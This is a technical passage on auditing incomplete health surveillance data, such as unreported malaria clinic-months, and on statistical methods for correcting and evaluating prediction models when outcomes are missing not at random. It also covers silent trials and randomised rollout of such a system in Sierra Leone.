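In Uganda, the factors were 0.87 for all tests and 0.88 for positives. Reported positives were therefore about 14% too high, and a ministry that used them to order medicine would buy too much. The positivity rate was almost right, because tests and positives were overstated by nearly the same proportion. An audit can therefore show that a dataset is suitable for a model that predicts the positivity rate but not for one that predicts the number of positives.

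Errors can also cancel within a single item. If two clinics each have 100 cases in their registers, and one reports 150 and the other 50, the factor for the pair is a perfect 1.00. Konaté-Touré and colleagues therefore also used a measure that adds up the errors regardless of direction:

accuracy = 100% − 100% × (sum of absolute differences) / (sum of register counts).

For the two clinics this gives 50%. In Nigeria, median accuracy for positive tests was 86% at facilities in Oyo State and 43% in Sokoto State. Like Benin, Oyo had a monthly check of used test cassettes, and Sokoto did not. That may explain the difference, but the two states differ in many other ways. A single national correction would leave Sokoto's figures too high and make Oyo's too low.

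A report can be right even when its verification factor is low. Before sending a form, staff sometimes find test results in patients' files that nobody had copied into the register, and add them to the total. The report is then closer to the truth than the register, and correcting it with the verification factor would make it less accurate. Auditors can discover this in their interviews.

### Whether repeated audits improve the records

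Sierra Leone rebuilt its disease reporting after the Ebola epidemic and audited it four times between 2016 and 2018. Njuguna and colleagues counted a weekly malaria report as accurate if its figure was within 5% of the register's. The share of accurate reports rose from 36.8% in the first audit to 56.3% in the fourth. Most of the improvement came between the first two audits, and the later changes were small enough to be due to chance.

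The audits may not have caused the improvement. The government brought in electronic reporting and more supervision during the same period, and there was no comparison group. Auditors found counting errors at 86% of facilities in the last round, up from 73% in the first, although large errors had become rarer. By 2018 the national factor was 1.00 even though 44% of the reports were still inaccurate, because over-reporting in some districts had cancelled under-reporting in others.

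A more intensive programme had larger effects. *Effect of data quality improvement intervention on health management information system data* (Mulissa, Wendrad and colleagues, 2020) followed 20 facilities in three Ethiopian districts where project staff recounted the registers every month, discussed the results with health workers and trained them. The average factor for fourth antenatal visits rose from 0.55 before the programme to 0.85 during it and 0.96 in the following year. The factor for syphilis tests in pregnancy rose from 0.53 to 0.99. In one district, though, the factor for first antenatal visits improved from 0.84 to 1.01 and then slipped to 0.90. This study had no comparison group either, and the organisers had picked districts whose leaders were keen to improve.

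Better records create a new problem for a model trained on the old ones. Suppose a clinic provides 100 fourth antenatal visits every month. If its factor improves from 0.55 to 0.96, the number of visits it reports falls from 182 to 104. That is a 43% drop in the model's data, although only the counting has changed. Developers should record the date of each audit or training programme and check for a jump in the data at that point, just as they would when a payment starts.

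### Visiting the silent months

None of these audits measured what happened when a facility sent no report. To find that out, the ministry has to sample the facility-months with no report. In the earlier example, the ministry expected reports for 1,000 facility-months and received 800, of which 80 (10%) had an outbreak. It now draws 50 of the 200 missing facility-months at random and sends teams to read the registers. They find outbreaks in 20 of the 50, or 40%. If missing reports were unrelated to outbreaks, the teams would have found about five.

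The ministry combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

outbreak rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

The margin of error comes only from the silent months, because the ministry has a report for all the others. It is

1.96 × 0.2 × √[(0.4 × 0.6 / 49) × (1 − 50/200)] = 2.4 percentage points.

The last factor under the square root adjusts for the teams having visited a quarter of all the silent months. The outbreak rate is therefore between about 13.6% and 18.4%, which excludes the 10% estimated from the reports alone. To halve the margin of error, the teams would have to visit about 114 of the 200 silent months instead of 50.

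The calculation requires a random sample. In Kenya's Nandi County, the database showed confirmed malaria cases rising from 1,284 in January 2021 to 4,985 in May. Investigators visited 12 facilities and found no outbreak under way (Githinji, Odhiambo and colleagues, 2024, *Role of surveillance data in detecting malaria outbreaks in an epidemic-prone region*). But records at two of the facilities showed that cases had passed the threshold for emergency action earlier in the year, and the local surveillance teams had neither reported nor investigated this. Visits can thus uncover outbreaks that the reporting system missed. However, the investigators had chosen facilities with many malaria cases, so their results can't show how common missed outbreaks were in the county.

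Teams should also not replace a clinic they can't reach with an easier one nearby, although WHO's procedure allows it. The same washed-out road may have stopped both the clinic's reports and the team's visit. It is better to keep the clinic in the sample, try again later and count it as missing if that fails too. Suppose the teams find registers for only 45 of the 50 months, and 18 of those 45 had outbreaks. If none of the other five months had an outbreak, the overall rate is 15.2%, and if all five did, it is 17.2%. The range is still narrow enough to be useful because so few months are missing.

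Reading several silent months at one clinic saves travel, but it gives less information than reading the same number of months spread across different clinics, because months at the same clinic tend to be similar. The formula above would understate the margin of error for a sample that includes several months from one clinic.

### Audited months as a test set

The visits also let auditors test the model on cases that never entered the data, which is impossible with a held-out set of reports. Suppose the ministry has trained a model to flag facility-months with a likely outbreak, using rainfall and earlier reports. Besides the 50 silent months, auditors recount the registers for a random 100 of the 800 reported months. Each audited reported month then represents eight months, and each audited silent month represents four.

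| | Reported months | Silent months | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility-months | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Audited | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Outbreaks that auditors found | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Estimated outbreaks in total | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Estimated outbreaks flagged | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| Share flagged | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The model would appear to find 80% of outbreaks if it were tested only on reported months. It actually finds about 55%, and it misses most of the outbreaks in silent months, when the ministry has no other information. Pooling the 150 audited months without weights would give 14 out of 30 outbreaks found, or 47%, which is too low because the auditors visited a larger share of the silent months than of the reported months.

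The developer must not train the model on the months used to test it. If the ministry wants to use audited months for both, it should divide them at random before anyone looks at the results. The model must also receive only the information it would have had at the time. Once a team has read a silent month's register, the number of tests or the stock of medicine from that visit can easily slip into the features, and the model will then look better than it can be in use.

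Small audits give imprecise estimates. If the model flagged 6 of 20 outbreaks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. An audit of this size can show that the model does worse in silent months than in reported ones, where it flagged 80%, but it can't reliably separate two similar models or measure performance in individual districts.

### What a perfect recount can miss

Suppose 1,000 children in a district fall ill with malaria, 600 of them come to a clinic, and staff write down 540 in the register. If the clinics report 540, their verification factor is 1.00, although the database contains only 54% of the cases. An audit that compares reports with registers can't find the other 460 children, because they are in neither.

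Other records at the clinic can reveal some of the 60 children who came but were not written down. Under WHO's checklist, supervisors pick ten patients from the outpatient register and look for them in the laboratory register. This check finds tests missing from the laboratory register, but not patients missing from the outpatient register. To find those patients, the auditor has to start with names in the laboratory register and look for them in the outpatient register.

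Auditors can also check registers against medicine stocks. If a clinic began the quarter with 400 treatments, received 600 and has 300 left, then 700 have left its stock. If its register lists only 560 treated patients, 140 treatments are unaccounted for. Staff may have treated people without recording them or thrown away expired packs, or someone may have stolen the medicine.

Auditors sometimes find no records to recount. In Sierra Leone, auditors could not find the registers at 10.6% of facilities. Of the 112 Bangladeshi facilities that Huda and colleagues selected, four, including a district hospital, had no paper records. The researchers excluded these four, along with facilities that had closed or merged. A clinic that loses its registers may well also miscount or fail to report, so excluding it tends to make the data look better. An audit should state how many facilities it lost and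 why.

Nor can a recount expose patients whom staff invented in the register, as the circumcision programme in Zimbabwe showed.

### Asking households

Auditors can find the 400 sick children who never came to a clinic only in the community. In a household survey, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask, for example, whether a child has had a fever in the past two weeks and where the family sought care. The answers do not depend on whether a clinic kept a record.

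Suppose interviewers in one district find 300 children who recently had a fever, 150 from poorer households and 150 from better-off ones. Only 30 of the poorer children went to a clinic that reports to the ministry, compared with 60 of the better-off children. Clinic reports would miss 70% of the fevers and include twice as many better-off children as poorer ones, even though equal numbers were ill. Recounting the clinic registers would not reveal this. If the survey includes a blood test, it can also show how many of the fevers were malaria.

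Surveys and audits can disagree sharply about the same health system. Arsenault and colleagues cite a comparison in which Ethiopia's routine data put the share of fully vaccinated children at 89%, while a household survey put it at 39%. A 2016 audit of reports on the third dose of a main childhood vaccine found that they were on average only about 4% higher than the registers (a factor of 0.96). Full vaccination requires several vaccines, so the measures are not identical, but if the audit is right, over-reporting by clinics explains little of the gap.

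The population figures explain part of the gap. The ministry calculates coverage by dividing the number of vaccinations by an estimated number of children, which Ethiopia was still projecting from its 2007 census. If the projection is too low, coverage comes out too high even when every clinic counts correctly. But the projection would have had to miss more than half the children to explain the whole gap, so false register entries, differences in definition or mothers' faulty memories probably contributed. Arsenault and colleagues recommend relying on counts of services rather than coverage rates for now. Counts help track one district over time, but a model that compares districts still needs each district's population.

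A fair comparison uses the same definition, period and area in both sources. The survey should also ask which facility a family used, because private clinics that don't report would otherwise make the official data look worse than they are. Repeating the comparison over time can distinguish a constant gap caused by different methods from a new distortion, as it did when Gavi began paying for vaccinations.

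### After the cuts to the surveys

Many of the best household surveys came from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, whose work largely stopped after the 2025 aid cuts. Existing surveys remain useful, but each describes a particular year. Countries were typically surveyed about every five years, so a country that misses a round may have to check a new model against answers almost ten years old. If clinics have closed or begun to charge fees since then, the share of sick children who reach a clinic will have changed, and the old survey will give the wrong correction.

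Population figures are also going out of date. Arsenault and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 14 countries in eastern and southern Africa, in which the typical census behind the official projections dated from 2009. When coverage rates look wrong, a ministry with an old census and an old survey can't tell which one caused the problem.

Cheaper checks are taking over some of the auditing. WHO's *Module 3*, part of a toolkit on HIV testing data, cites "current funding constraints and reduced partner support" and recommends that countries prioritise simple checks at facilities. Staff compare a tenth of the entries in the testing register with patients' records, and review their totals before sending them. The toolkit reserves nationally representative audits for persistent problems or for checking national estimates. Frequent facility checks should reduce counting errors, but they can't replace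 a household survey because the register includes only people who came for a test.

Other surveys can fill some of the gap. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys ask households many of the same questions, and a ministry could add a few questions about recent illness and care to the income and employment surveys that national statistics offices run. A developer who needs an answer for one district can also pay for a small survey there. If it covers 300 recently ill children and finds that 30% reached a reporting clinic, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more if the interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes. Phone surveys cost less, but they miss families without a phone, who are also likely to be among those who never reach a clinic.

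## Correcting a model and testing how far its results depend on assumptions

Visits and surveys seldom fill every gap, so a developer usually has to assume something about the values that are still missing. It helps to first work out the range of possible results without any assumptions. In the example of 1,000 facility-months, the ministry knows of 80 outbreaks in the 800 reported months, and the 200 silent months could contain anywhere from 0 to 200 more. The outbreak rate is therefore between 8% and 28%, limits that statisticians call bounds.

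The rate must fall within this range, whatever the missing reports would have shown. Suppose the ministry will send out emergency medicine if the rate reaches 15%. The range extends both below and above 15%, so the ministry needs to narrow it, which requires more information or an assumption. The ministry cannot tell from the reports which assumption is right, so it also needs to know how much the answer would change if the assumption were wrong.

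### Assuming that silent months resemble reported ones

The most common corrections, multiple imputation and inverse-probability weighting, both assume that the data are missing at random (MAR).

Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, produces several complete copies of the data. With m copies, the variance of the averaged estimate is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where W is the average variance within a copy and B is the variance between the copies' estimates. The second term allows for the uncertainty about the missing values. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, give an example with 4,882 Australian children, 34% of whom had at least one gap. They made 40 copies, following a rule of thumb that the number of copies should at least equal the percentage of incomplete rows.

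If the ministry knows nothing else about the silent months, it gives each one a 10% chance of an outbreak. The copies then contain an average of 20 outbreaks in the silent months, and the estimated rate is 10%, even if overload caused the silence and the true rate is 16%. Filling in labels this way also does little to improve a predictive model, because the new labels come from the same features that the model already uses. Imputation is more useful for filling gaps in the features.

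Inverse-probability weighting leaves the gaps empty and gives more weight to reports of a kind that seldom arrive. If π(X) is the chance of a report from a facility with features X, then

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum over reports of Y / π(X).

In the invented flooded district, forms arrived from 40% of flooded clinics and 90% of dry ones. Each form from a flooded clinic therefore counts as 2.5 clinics (1/0.4), and each form from a dry one as 1.11 (1/0.9). The 16 high counts from flooded clinics become 40 and the 9 from dry clinics become 10, which gives the correct total of 50. A developer can use the same weights when training a model. The method becomes unstable when clinics are very unlikely to report. If only 2% of flooded clinics reported, each form would stand for 50 clinics, and one unusual clinic could determine the result.

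Weighting also fails when staff act on something that is not in the data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, doctors test only the 50 with alarming symptoms, and 20 of those are ill. A model trained on the tested patients will predict a 40% risk for a normal ECG. Weighting by the ECG does not change this prediction, because all 50 patients get the same weight.

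Some newer methods, called doubly robust, combine weights with predictions of the missing values, and give the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. But both depend on the recorded features, so both can be wrong if something unrecorded affects which values are missing.

### Modelling why facilities report

A selection model tries to estimate how reporting depends on the missing value. In the version that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s, a facility reports when a hidden score is above zero, and the unexplained parts of the score and of the caseload follow a joint bell curve. If μ is the average caseload for facilities with given features, then

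average caseload in reports = μ + c × φ(s)/Φ(s).

Here, s is the predictable part of the score, Φ(s) is the chance of a report, φ(s) is the height of the standard bell curve at s, and c is the covariance between the two unexplained parts. If overloaded clinics stop reporting, c is negative and the reported caseload is too low.

To estimate c, the analyst needs something that changes reporting but not malaria, such as the randomly chosen reminder calls in the earlier example. Facilities that got a call sent 90% of their reports, and the others sent 70%. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.195 for the first group and 0.497 for the second. Suppose the typical reported count (the geometric mean, since the model uses logarithms) is 50 cases with a reminder and 43 without. The two equations give c = −0.5 and a typical count of about 55 for all months, reported or not, which is higher than the typical reported count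 in either group.

Without such a variable, software will still produce an estimate, but that estimate relies on the assumed bell curve. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, describe the model in that case as only weakly identified, and even harder to fit when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether an outbreak occurred. Using a variable that affects malaria as well as reporting, such as rain, will give a wrong estimate, possibly with a small margin of error.

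### Stating how the silent months differ

A pattern-mixture model makes no attempt to estimate the difference between silent and reported months. The analyst chooses it and states it openly. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual form is

log-odds of an outbreak in a silent month = log-odds in a similar reported month + δ.

When δ is 0, the data are missing at random (MAR). In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation for a range of δ values. In the example, the overall rate is 8% plus a fifth of the rate in silent months.

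| δ | Outbreak rate in silent months | Overall outbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.81 | 20% | 12% |
| 1.58 | 35% | 15% |
| 1.79 | 40% | 16% |
| 2.20 | 50% | 18% |

The tipping point, where the ministry's decision changes, is a rate of 35% in silent months, or 3.5 times the reported rate. The ministry therefore only needs to know whether the actual rate in those months is above or below 35%.

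Multiple imputation can include the shift, and Nguyen and colleagues show how to do this when several columns have gaps, using a separate δ for each column that needs one. Some columns may not need one, because certain MNAR gaps leave the estimate correct. A sensitivity analysis matters most where a value may affect whether it is recorded. The method fails if the range of δ is too narrow, because the result then looks secure even though nobody has tried the values that would change it. A single δ for the whole country can also hide a few districts where a missing report nearly always means an outbreak.

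### Judging whether the tipping point is plausible

Few district officers could say whether a δ of 1.58 is realistic, but the ministry can restate it as reporting rates. At the tipping point, 70 of the 150 outbreak months are silent, so clinics would have reported in 53% of outbreak months (80 of 150) and 85% of other months (720 of 850). An officer may well know whether clinics fail to report almost half the time during an outbreak. The ministry should ask several officers separately, before they know which answer would bring medicine to their district.

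Late reports also help in judging the outbreak rate among reports that never came. Suppose 60 of the 800 reports arrived only after repeated calls, and 15 of these (25%) showed an outbreak, compared with 65 of the 740 that came on time (9%). A rate of 35% among the missing reports would then be believable. If late and punctual reports had the same outbreak rate, a rate of 35% would mean that clinics that never reported were very different from those that reported late.

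Evidence from other places also helps in judging which ratios are plausible. In Senegal in 2014, missing months had an estimated 1.5 times as many cases as reported months. This excess reflects only which facilities and seasons were missing. Cases and outbreaks are different measures, but a ratio as high as 3.5 for outbreaks would probably need a further cause, such as outbreaks stopping clinics from reporting.

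The ministry may also have a record that reflects outbreaks but does not affect reporting, such as the school absences described earlier. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses AI-generated summaries as this kind of record and replaces the single answer with an interval that widens as the analyst relaxes the assumption. The ministry can do the same by hand. The earlier estimate of 16% assumed that absences were high in 25% of months without an outbreak, whether or not the clinic reported. If the figure for silent months without an outbreak was instead 20%, the estimate rises to 17.1%. If it was 30%, perhaps because floods closed schools in some of those months, the estimate falls to 14.7%, which is below the threshold, so an error of five percentage points in this assumption is enough to change the decision.

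The surest evidence comes from reading registers, but the number of visits depends on how close the answer is to the tipping point. The 50 random visits in the earlier example put the rate in silent months at 40%, with a margin of 12 percentage points either way, so they did not rule out 35%. For the interval around a finding of 40% to exclude 35%, the teams must visit about 130 of the 200 silent months:

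1.96 × √[(0.4 × 0.6 / 129) × (1 − 130/200)] = 5 percentage points.

Even then, if the true figure is 40%, the sample has only about an even chance of coming out high enough. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 160 visits in total. If emergency medicine costs little compared with the harm of a missed outbreak, the ministry should send it rather than pay for another 110 visits. If the threshold were 12%, the tipping point would be 20%, and the first 50 visits would have settled the question.

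### Adding the known rate of a disease

Hospitals seldom know how many untested patients are ill, but health agencies often know how common a disease is in the whole population. In their work on domain constraints, Balachandar and colleagues build this knowledge into a model:

- risk score: r = Xβ + Z
- chance of disease = S(r)
- chance of a test = S(αr + XΔ)

S is a curve that turns a score into a probability, and Z is anything the doctor notices that is not in the data. The coefficients Δ capture reasons for testing other than risk, such as a screening policy. The model has two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the average risk at the known rate of the disease. The expertise constraint sets some of the coefficients in Δ to zero, on the assumption that doctors mostly test according to risk. For example, a patient's height should not affect whether she gets a cancer test once the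 model allows for her risk.

Researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged up to 45 in UK Biobank, a large health study. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. With no assumption about the untested women, the overall rate could be between about 1.5% and 50.5%. The published rate is 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. Without the 2% rate as a constraint, the model predicted that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence, because it had learned from women who were unusual in being tested so young.

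Among tested women, the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a cancer rate of 6.0%, compared with 1.8% for the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came to a later visit, the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. This check is useful, but women who return may differ from those who do not. The expertise constraint cannot be tested where outcomes are missing, because a feature that seems irrelevant to testing may affect it in ways nobody recorded. The national rate may also be wrong for Biobank's volunteers. Similarly, if a ministry borrowed an outbreak rate from another region, that rate might be wrong for its own.

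### Using neighbours to find unreported floods

Complaints alone can't tell a city whether a quiet area had no flood or an unreported one. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, rely on the fact that floods spread across neighbouring areas. If A is 1 for a flooded area and −1 for a dry one, the chance of a flood given the neighbours is

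1 / (1 + exp[−2(θ₀ + θ₁ × sum of the neighbours' A)]).

The parameter θ₀ sets how common floods are, and θ₁ sets how closely neighbouring areas resemble each other. A flooded area is reported with probability ψ, which depends on features such as income and home ownership.

Suppose data from neighbouring areas suggest a 60% chance of a flood in each of two areas, and neither has any recorded complaints. If residents of the first area report 80% of floods, the chance of a flood there falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or 23%. If residents of the second report only 20%, the chance there is still 55%, so an inspector should visit the second area first.

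The researchers fitted the model to complaints about street flooding from roughly the first four hours after Hurricane Ida reached New York in 2021. By then, 177 of 2,221 census tracts had reported a flood. They estimated θ₁ at 0.15, which means that each neighbouring tract that changes from dry to flooded multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8. In predicting which tracts would report floods over the following days, the model ranked a tract that reported above one that did not 68% of the time, compared with 63% to 65% for two simpler spatial methods. A version with the same reporting rate for every tract did equally well on this test, but it would have sent fewer of 100 inspections to non-white residents and people without a high-school degree.

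This is a weak test of whether the model finds floods, because later complaints have the same bias as earlier ones. On simulated floods, where the truth was known, the version with varying reporting rates clearly did better. The real data can't confirm the assumptions that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen and that floods spread as the formula describes. The second assumption can fail when, for example, a blocked drain floods one street but not the streets around it.

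The later New York study with city inspections shows how misleading a test on complaints can be. Balachandar and colleagues found that predictions from a model trained only on complaints had a correlation of 0.54 with later complaints but only 0.10 with inspectors' ratings. For the model that also used inspections, the correlations were 0.24 with complaints and 0.53 with ratings. Anyone who chose between the models by how well they predicted complaints would have picked the wrong one. However, inspections covered only five of the 139 types of problem. For the rest, the model assumes that people's reporting matches the average for those five, and checking that would require more inspections.

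### Learning from officials who differ in strictness

When officials decide whose outcome becomes known, differences between officials can replace some assumptions. In the bail example, courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Chen and colleagues use the differences between judges to narrow the range of possible answers, without assuming anything about how judges use unrecorded information. They calculate each judge's lowest possible rate by counting every unknown outcome as a "no", and the highest by counting every one as a "yes". Since the judges all see similar defendants, the true rate must lie within every judge's range.

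The ministry can do the same with its reminder calls, which make some facilities "lenient" about reporting.

| | Facility-months | Silent | Reported outbreaks | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 500 | 50 | 48 | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| No reminder | 500 | 150 | 32 | 6.4% | 36.4% |

Ignoring chance differences between the two groups, the rate is between 9.6% and 19.6%, a range half as wide as the original 8% to 28%. The ministry had earlier used the same calls to calculate a single figure of 16%, but that required a further assumption about which facilities respond to the calls.

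Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans where they knew who had repaid. They invented ten loan officers, assigned applicants to them at random and hid the outcomes of applicants the officers rejected. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as no correction. The new methods helped more when the officers' decisions depended more on unrecorded information. The method based on ranges outperformed the one based on exact rates, even when the extra assumption held, probably because the exact method has to estimate an unstable ratio.

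These officers were simulated, so they could affect only whether a label existed, but real officers may also affect the outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that both approves loans and sets interest rates, which affect whether borrowers repay. If strict officers also charged higher rates, comparing them with lenient officers would give the wrong answer, and repayment records alone would not reveal the error. The same problem would arise in a child-welfare system if caseworkers who referred more families also helped them more.

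### Combining a few true labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference has become a popular way to stretch a small number of checked cases. For an average, its basic formula is

average prediction for unlabelled cases + average of (true value − prediction) for labelled cases.

The second term corrects the predictions only if they are wrong by the same amount on average in both groups. Song and colleagues broke this condition in a housing-price test by making expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew with the preference for expensive homes. Using only the labelled homes did not avoid it.

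The method is useful when the labels come from a random audit. Suppose a model predicts an average outbreak rate of 25% for the unvisited silent months. For the 50 months that auditors visited, it predicted 24%, but they found outbreaks in 40%. Adding that difference of 16 percentage points to the 25% gives an estimate of 41% for the unvisited silent months, and the overall outbreak rate is again about 16%. If the predictions are good, the margin of error will be smaller than with the 50 visits alone.

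The model must not have been trained on the audited months. In one test by Song and colleagues, reusing the training labels made the errors look so small that, for some estimates, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time.

### Testing a model for a different population

A ministry may want to know how a model will perform in a district where it has no labels at all. Missing labels in the original district then combine with differences between the two populations. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both by giving each labelled case the weight

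(share of such cases in the new population / share in the old one) × 1/(chance of a label).

Suppose a ministry developed a model in a district where 800 of 1,000 children live near a clinic. The ministry has labels for 90% of those children and 25% of the 200 remote ones, and the model is wrong for 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. The error rate on labelled children is 11%. In the new district, 60% of children are remote, three times the share in the first, so each labelled remote child gets a weight of 3/0.25, or 12, while each labelled child near a clinic gets 0.56. The weighted error rate is 22%, twice the unweighted rate, but it depends heavily on 15 wrong predictions for remote children.

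Their full method adds a prediction of the model's error to make the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights. It requires four assumptions:

- Among cases with the same features, whether a label exists has nothing to do with the outcome.
- The same features imply the same risk in both places.
- Every kind of case has some chance of a label.
- The old population includes the kinds of people found in the new one.

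The data can cast doubt on the last two, but cannot directly test the first two.

Ulichney and Coston tested their method on records from US intensive-care units. With simulated outcomes, it had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the original one. They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was well below theirs in two of the hospitals. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no result. In a further simulation, an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance that it was recorded, and all the methods became more biased as the factor's influence grew. The new method can therefore correct for missing outcomes and differences between hospitals' patients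 together, but not when data are missing not at random.

### Ranges for error rates and gaps between groups

Bounds and tipping points also apply to a model's accuracy. The ministry's outbreak model flagged 64 of the 80 outbreaks in reported months, or 80%. Suppose it also flagged 40 of the 200 silent months. At best, outbreaks occurred in only those 40 silent months, and the model found 104 of 120 outbreaks, or 87%. At worst, they occurred in only the 160 silent months it did not flag, and it found 64 of 240, or 27%.

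If the ministry accepts the auditors' estimate of 80 outbreaks in silent months, the range narrows to between 40% and 65%. If it requires the model to find at least 60% of all outbreaks before using it, the model would have to find 32 of the 80 in silent months, or 40%. The auditors' figure was 30%, but their sample was too small to rule out 40%. The model probably falls short, but the ministry would need more visits to be sure.

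Gaps between groups are even less certain, because both groups' figures can be wrong. Suppose half the facility-months are urban and half rural.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Facility-months | 500 | 500 |
| Silent months | 25 | 175 |
| Outbreaks in reported months | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Silent months that the model flagged | 5 | 35 |
| Lowest possible share of all outbreaks flagged | 53% | 18% |
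| Highest possible share of all outbreaks flagged | 82% | 89% |

In the months with reports, the model treats urban and rural areas equally. If we assume nothing about the months without reports, the model could be 64 percentage points better for urban areas or 36 points better for rural ones.

Fawkes and colleagues carried out this kind of analysis on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. On average, even small amounts of bias in the data could make a fairness measure uninformative. In one income dataset, they trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. If 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows. Comparing the share of each group that a model selects was more robust, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. But a model can flag equal shares of urban and rural months and still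 miss far more rural outbreaks than urban ones.

These limits describe the worst case, and outside knowledge can narrow them. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which one produces a reassuring result. Suppose the auditors' averages hold in both areas, with outbreaks in 40% of silent months and the model flagging 30% of those. The model then detects 35 of 50 urban outbreaks (70%) and 53 of 110 rural ones (48%). The two rates, which had appeared equal, differ by 22 percentage points only because rural clinics are silent more often.

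To find out whether the averages hold in both areas, the ministry has to choose which missing monthly reports to follow up with visits next. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies a similar choice for estimating a model's average loss in its worst cases. It shows that, for a fixed model, the best way to spend a budget is to rank missing outcomes by how much uncertainty collecting each one would remove per unit of cost. This ranking would not always send teams to the area with the most missing reports, because a remote clinic may cost as much to reach as several nearby ones.

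## Trying the system out and deciding whether to deploy it

A model can pass every check so far without having run on live data, which may arrive late, in a different format or not at all. The ministry can test for these problems by running the model alongside its current method without acting on the predictions. To learn whether acting on them helps anyone, it then has to introduce the model in some randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest.

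### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions in real time but nobody acts on them. The ministry goes on dividing its medicine as before. Each month it saves the model's forecast, along with a copy of the data available that day, and later compares the forecast with what happened. Developers must leave the model unchanged throughout, or they will be testing several models for a month or two each.

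Such a trial can expose faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. On earlier data its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case above a random non-case, was 0.90. In the silent trial the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the mix of ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

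A silent trial also needs a reliably recorded outcome to check predictions against. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The hospital records when each patient leaves, so it could check the predictions fully. A ministry that compares malaria forecasts with facility reports would repeat the weakness of Allegheny County's live trial, which tested predictions against the same incomplete label used in the training data. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials in health care. Nearly all reported standard accuracy measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against patients' true condition.

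The ministry should therefore audit a random sample of facility-months from the trial, including those with no report. To compare the model with current practice, it can focus on clinics where the two disagree. Suppose there is enough emergency medicine for 100 of 1,000 clinics. The model and the current method choose the same 70, and each chooses 30 that the other does not. Auditors visit those 60 clinics and find outbreaks at 12 of the model's 30 and 5 of the current method's 30. The model would have reached seven more outbreaks, however many there were at the 70 clinics chosen by both. To learn how many outbreaks both methods missed, the auditors would also need to visit some of the other 870 clinics.

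*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to record how often data are missing and how often the model is applied to patients it was not designed for. A ministry could likewise count the clinics for which the model had no recent report.

### Choosing the first districts at random

A silent trial cannot show whether using the model improves anything. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI, like any other intervention, needs a prospective test of its effect on patients, ideally a randomised one. A practical way for a ministry to do this is a staged rollout, in which every district eventually gets the system but a lottery decides which ones get it first. If officials chose the first districts themselves, they might pick ones that would probably have improved anyway, such as those with keen managers and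 good records.

The outcome data should come from a source that was not used to train the model and that the model's users do not record. Interviewers could ask a random sample of patients leaving each clinic whether they received the medicine they needed, or ask households whether a sick child was treated.

The number of districts matters more than the number of clinics, because clinics in one district share roads, managers and outbreaks. If each district has m clinics and ρ is the correlation between clinics in the same district, the variance of the result is larger than for independent clinics by a factor of about

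1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 66 clinics per district and a correlation of 0.05 between clinics in the same district, the number of clinics has to be divided by 4.25 to find how many independent clinics would give the same information, so 1,000 clinics are equivalent to about 235. The lottery also needs enough possible results. There are only six ways to choose two districts out of four, so even the most favourable ranking of districts would occur by chance one time in six. Choosing five out of 16 can be done in 4,368 ways, which reduces that chance to one in 4,368.

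### The medicines system in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone chose five of its 16 districts in this way to try out a system for allocating medicine. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the pilot. The country gives pregnant women and young children free medicines, which a national agency sends to health facilities each quarter. Agency officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled, although some facilities had more than they could use. The agency's spreadsheet assumed that demand would equal the average of the previous three months, so it missed seasonal changes.

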